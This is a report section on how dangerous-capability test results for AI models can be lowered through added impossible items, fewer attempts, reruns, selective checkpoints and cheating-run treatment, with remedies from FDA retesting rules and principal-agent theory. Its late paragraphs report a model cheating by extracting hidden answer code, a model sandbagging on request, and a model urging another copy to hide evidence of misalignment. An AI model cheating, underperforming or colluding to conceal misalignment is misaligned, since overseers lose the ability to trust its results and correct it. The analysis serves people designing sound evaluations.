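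Evaluators can also fix the whole plan in advance, including the sample size, the number of successes allowed and how to handle missing results. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) does this for a small language model trained in repeated rounds. Each new version must pass four preset checks before release, and an unmeasured check counts as failed. This rule would stop a developer from treating an unfinished dangerous-capability test as evidence of safety. Bhardwaj allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few trials to decide. That is more accurate than a pass or a fail, but the developer must still decide in advance whether an inconclusive result blocks release. The plan should also forbid repeating a failed test until it passes.

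Tighter inspection after a failure also transfers well to AI models. Dodge described a system in which inspections become stricter as quality falls and as the tested characteristic becomes more important. If a model fails a test with 59 attempts, its developer could require 299 attempts without a success for its next few models. This would rule out success rates of 1% or higher, instead of 5% or higher.

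In factories, inspectors often check every unit in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives a formula for the long-run defect rate after this step. With the 59-unit plan and large lots, that rate never exceeds about 0.6%, however bad the incoming lots are, because inspectors end up checking almost every very bad lot in full. The equivalent for an AI model is a filter that checks every answer, which is possible because checking an answer doesn't use it up, as test-firing a bullet does. But the 0.6% limit holds only if inspection catches every defect. If half of a model's answers to some group of requests gave dangerous help, and the filter missed a tenth of those, 5% of all its answers to that group would still give dangerous help.

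## Can an aggregation rule be manipulated to pass a threshold?

Whoever chooses the items, the number of attempts and the model version can lower the score under any common aggregation rule. Developers usually make these choices, and they have a reason to want low scores on dangerous-capability tests, because crossing a threshold can mean extra safeguards, a delayed release or limits on who may use the model.

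There is no proven public case of a developer manipulating a test to stay below a dangerous-capability threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would need to know the number of attempts, the reruns and the full list of versions tested to detect manipulation, and developers often don't publish these details. The documented cases of selective testing come from a public leaderboard, where companies want high scores, and from drug manufacturing.

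### How a developer could lower each result

The examples in the table are calculations based on the assumption that a developer wants a low score. No developer is known to have done what they describe. The first two examples use Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 48 cyber challenges.

| Rule | Way to lower the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add items the model fails | 42 impossible items cut the mean from 5.8% to 3.1% |
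| High quantile | Add items the model fails | The same 42 items cut the 90th percentile from 40% to zero |
| Any-of-k rate | Make fewer attempts | An item with a 5% success rate falls from 92% with 50 attempts to 23% with five |
| Highest score among versions | Test fewer versions | If all versions are truly at 50%, the highest score averages 57.7% for ten versions and 50% for one |
| All-of-k rate | Require more successes in a row | An item with an 80% success rate falls from 64% for two in a row to 17% for eight |
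| Weakest step | Count an unnecessary step that the model fails | A route with scores of 60, 60 and 60 falls from 60 to 5 if a fourth step scores 5 |
| Number of tests above threshold | Retire tests | A rule that requires three alarms can never trigger if only two tests remain |
| Any rule | Rerun the test and report the best outcome | A 20% chance of passing becomes 67% over five tries |
| Any rule | Report a weak checkpoint | The lowest score among five versions that are truly at 50% averages about 44% |

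Adding impossible items lowers the mean but leaves the maximum at 66%. Making fewer attempts lowers the any-of-k rate but, on average, leaves the mean unchanged. A developer who has to publish the mean, the maximum and the any-of-k rate would therefore need more than one trick to lower all three. Counting refusals as successes stops a developer from lowering the scores by making the model refuse more often.

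Evaluators can also make many of these changes for legitimate reasons. They add hard items because models have solved the old ones, and they retire tests that no longer distinguish between models. If they publish results for the old and new items separately, readers can see whether a lower score came from the model or from the mix of items.

### Running the test again

Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test, meaning that it scores below the threshold. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a developer who runs the test up to five times and publishes only a passing result has a 67% chance of getting one.

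Reruns can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing a test, and staff look for faults in the test only after an alarming result. If they find a fault after half of the alarming results and then rerun the test once, the model's chance of passing rises to 62.5%, even if every fault was real but had no effect on the score.

Having people verify every recorded success protects against grader errors but creates a similar imbalance. Reviewers will find the successes that came from shortcuts but not the failures that came from broken tools. Checking a random sample of failures just as closely would correct this.

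### What an upper confidence limit fixes

A developer gains nothing from making too few attempts if the upper confidence limit, rather than the observed score, has to be below the threshold. The table shows the chances of passing when the threshold is a 5% success rate and the limit is the exact upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Attempts | Dangerous model (10% success rate), observed rate must be below 5% | Dangerous model, upper limit must be below 5% | Safer model (1% success rate), upper limit must be below 5% |
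|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 59 | 6% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 181 | 1% | Less than 0.01% | 96% |

With five attempts, the dangerous model has a 59% chance of having no successes and so passing on its observed rate. If the upper limit is compared with the threshold instead, no model can pass with five attempts, because the limit is 45% even after five failures. Under this rule, a model at or above the threshold never has more than a 5% chance of passing, as long as the developer fixes the number of attempts in advance. The rule also gives a developer with a safer model a reason to run more attempts.

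The confidence limit doesn't stop a developer from rerunning the test until the model passes. A model exactly at the threshold can have a 5% chance of passing one test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. An evaluator who expects up to five tries could demand 99% confidence each time, which requires 90 failed attempts in a row instead of 59. Combining the attempts from every run is better, with a sequential method because the developer still decides when to stop.

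The limit also applies only to the setup tested, so a developer can still test a weak checkpoint, allow too few tokens or fill the test with items the model can't solve.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models using votes from users, who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test several variants in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard. Google tested ten in the same period.

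To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points by chance in the first case, and 38 points from a mixture of chance and real differences in the second.

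Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed parts of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. It also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this misses the most interesting point, that a company can still test dozens of models and pick the one with the highest score.

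New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, as does retesting a top-scoring checkpoint. A dangerous-capability test normally doesn't keep receiving new results, so a developer who tested 27 variants could publish the lowest score instead of the highest, and no later results would correct it.

Developers have also been selective about which versions of a model they test and report. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely evaluated a model both with and without its safeguards. For example, Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. The tests left out the version that mattered most for judging the danger, but this isn't evidence that Google meant to hide anything.

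### One set of runs, three time horizons

How evaluators treat a few doubtful runs can change a result more than any choice among variants. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

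| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If the threshold had been 40 hours, the model would have been below it under the standard method and above it under the other two.

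This is evidence of how much discretion matters, but not of manipulation. METR published all three figures and considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. But a developer who could choose the treatment after seeing the results could pick the one that gives the verdict it wants.

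METR's standard method makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the task as intended. It is the least cautious of the three methods for a danger threshold, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it, and exploiting a flaw in the test environment can itself be a dangerous skill.

A model can also lower its own score on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, its accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell by 16 percentage points. This shows that a current model can underperform on request, but not that any model has done so unprompted in a real capability test. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. Every aggregation rule uses the recorded outcomes, so deliberate underperformance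 biases all of them downwards. Suppose a model that could succeed half the time deliberately fails nine attempts in ten. Its mean falls from 50% to 5%, while its any-of-50 rate falls only from almost 100% to 92%. If it deliberately fails every attempt, all the rules give zero.

### Retesting in the drug industry

Drug companies also test their own products, and they can lose a whole batch over a bad result. In 1992, the US government asked the federal district court in New Jersey to restrict production at Barr Laboratories, which made 60 drug products, partly because of how the company handled failed tests. The court's 1993 decision, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, discusses retesting and averaging at length.

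If a chemical test gave a result outside the permitted range and a laboratory investigation found no clear cause, Barr had two more analysts test the same sample. The company released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results were within the range.

The US District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled that Barr could not rely on this two-out-of-three procedure. It held that a company can't justify releasing a batch when only half or two-thirds of the tests on the finished product pass. In a footnote, it suggested that seven passes in eight might be enough to overcome an unexplained failure, but that five in six would not be.

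A calculation supports the stricter standard. Suppose a borderline batch has a 50% chance of passing any one test. Under Barr's procedure, its chance of release could be as high as 62.5%. Requiring seven passing retests after a failure would reduce that chance to 50.4%.

The court also disagreed with the government's position that a single unexplained failure, even one tablet in a million, is enough to reject a batch. It declined to set a fixed number of retests, because the right number depends on the history of the product and the batch. But each company's procedure must specify when testing ends and the company decides on the batch.

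In its current, non-binding guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the phrase "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it passes and then disregarding the failures. The FDA wants companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results. If an investigation finds no laboratory error, the company has no scientific basis for discarding the original failure and should report and consider every result.

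FDA uses two examples to explain why averages can mislead. The permitted range in both is 90% to 110% of the labelled strength. In one, a first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, just within the range, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. In the other, results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the test may be unreliable. FDA accepts averaging when the written method specifies it beforehand, the measurements are repeats on a uniform sample, and they don't vary too much.

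A company can sometimes release a batch despite one bad result. In another of FDA's examples, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests close to 99%. The company might release the batch if a thorough investigation finds no problem in production and the product's other results agree with the retests.

FDA added relevant parts of the Barr decision to its guide for laboratory inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. Pink Sheet also reports that a later consent order required Barr to tell FDA about any results outside the permitted range for two years after the agency approved a product's validation, except for clearly documented laboratory errors. BioPharm International argues that the court's "peculiar" conclusions and FDA's response turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one.

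AI developers could adopt a similar rule: an alarming result counts unless they document a specific fault in the test. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model scores 56%, then 47% and 44% in two reruns. The average, 49%, is below the threshold. Under the FDA's approach, the developer would have to publish and explain all three results, and could use the average only if it had planned three runs from the start.

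### What theory says about testing your own product

Economists call such situations principal-agent problems. The principal, such as a regulator, controls access to a market, and the agent, such as a company, wants access and may know more about its product. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, study a regulator that approves drugs based on trials that drug companies pay for. They point out that a lower standard of evidence encourages companies to run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work.

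Let α be the chance that a bad product passes, R the value of passing and C the cost of the test. A company that knows its product is bad gains αR − C on average by testing it, so the test deters the company only if α is less than C/R. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* credits Tetenov with introducing this version of the problem and using a ratio of cost to profit to limit false approvals.

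AI tests are cheap compared with the value of a release, so a 5% error rate would deter almost no developers from rerunning a test until their model passes. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion, each attempt costs $168 (the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's solutions on Zero Energy), and the model succeeds on 5% of attempts. If the test requires 59 failures in a row and the developer stops each run at the first success, a run costs about $3,200 on average. The model passes almost 5% of the time, so each run is worth about $48 million. If the test requires 250 failures in a row, the average cost rises to only about $3,400, but the chance of passing drops to about 1 in 370,000. Each run is then worth about $2,700, so rerunning the test loses money on average.

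This calculation covers only a developer who hopes to pass by luck, not one who can pass by submitting a weak checkpoint. The risk of being caught would further discourage cheating only if outsiders had a realistic chance of detecting it.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a contract that discourages companies from testing products they know are bad. The reward depends on the strength of the evidence, calculated with the same mathematics as the betting method for sequential tests, and a bad product has a negative expected return. For an AI model, the bettor's imaginary money could determine how many people get access. A developer might start with permission for 1,000 users and multiply that number by the money won, up to a factor of 20. If the model's success rate is at or above the dangerous level, the money doesn't grow on average, so the expected number of users stays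 at or below 1,000. This approach might suit harms that grow with use, but 1,000 users could be far too many if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

In newer work, the company has more choices. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models how it decides whether to take part and how much evidence to collect. Developers have both choices under voluntary safety frameworks, where they can decide which tests to run. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach of Bates and colleagues to adaptive experiments.

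Selected data can still be useful if the reader knows about the selection. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found that the highest results from a larger sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random results, depending on the distribution of the data. In an earlier version, from 2018, they gave normally distributed measurement errors as a case in which selection makes the evidence more accurate, as long as the reader expects it.

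Suppose a model's true score on a test is 50%, and a developer runs the test ten times, with independent errors and a standard error of 5 percentage points per run. If the developer publishes only the lowest score, the published score will be 42.3% on average.

| What the evaluator has | Average error | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One random run | None | 5.0 |
| The lowest of ten, without knowing it | 7.7 points too low | 2.9 |
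| The lowest of ten, corrected by adding 7.7 points | None | 2.9 |
| The average of all ten | None | 1.6 |

The corrected lowest score is more accurate than the score from a single random run, and the full set of results is better still, but the evaluator can correct the lowest score only if they know there were ten runs.

Selection is much more damaging when each result is either a success or a failure. A developer could make 1,000 attempts and report only 59 that failed. Even a model that succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly fail at least 59 times in 1,000 attempts, so the report would provide almost no evidence about the success rate.

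### Remedies and their costs

Fixing the rules in advance takes little effort. Before testing, the developer would write down the items, the number of attempts, the model version, the treatment of refusals and cheating, and the maximum number of reruns. The main drawback is that a fixed rule can't allow for surprises, such as Astra's use of the wrong flaw in ExploitBench.

The FDA allows rare departures from the plan, but the company has to record and justify them. Before any extra retesting, it should write a protocol and get approval from its quality unit, the department that decides whether to release a batch. AI developers could give the same power to staff who don't report to the product team. Even so, a developer could try several rules in private and announce the one its model passes. Committing to a rule before the model finishes training would make this harder.

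Complete run logs would expose reruns and discarded variants. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score and limit the number of variants a company can test at once, such as to three. Transcripts of dangerous-capability tests can contain hazardous information, so developers can't publish all of them. They could publish the number of runs and the outcomes, and give the details to approved government bodies, as Bowen and colleagues propose for evaluations with and without safeguards. A developer that keeps its own log could leave runs out. If an evaluator hosts the test environment, every run there leaves a record that the developer doesn't control, but someone has to pay for hosting and security.

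A developer can't dilute a test if an evaluator draws the items at random from a pool that the developer didn't write. The evaluator can draw a fixed number from each level of difficulty so that the mix stays the same across models. The pool has to be much larger than the test, and building one that large is affordable for short questions but expensive for simulated networks.

Hidden items make it harder for a developer to train a model to fail particular questions. Training on test data can have a large effect. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding Chatbot Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. But companies that run their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt sent to them, and a developer could do the same during a capability test. To keep items hidden, the evaluator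 would have to replace used ones or run the model on machines the developer can't monitor, which requires the developer to trust the evaluator with the weights. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to find faulty questions.

Outside replication can also reveal weak elicitation, because evaluators can use their own prompts, tools and token budgets. They don't have to repeat every test. If a developer has manipulated four of 20 tests and an evaluator repeats five chosen at random, the evaluator has a 72% chance of including at least one manipulated test. If the developer manipulated only one, the chance is 25%. The evaluator also needs to run each test enough times to tell manipulation from ordinary variation between runs.

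The evaluator must also be free to publish its findings. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A guaranteed right to publish would make such work more independent, though developers might then share less.

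Replication also helps only if the evaluator tests the same model that the company will release. Under its current policy, Arena (2026) requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it submits before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. A similar declaration would take AI developers almost no effort, and an evaluator could check it by repeating part of the test on the released model.
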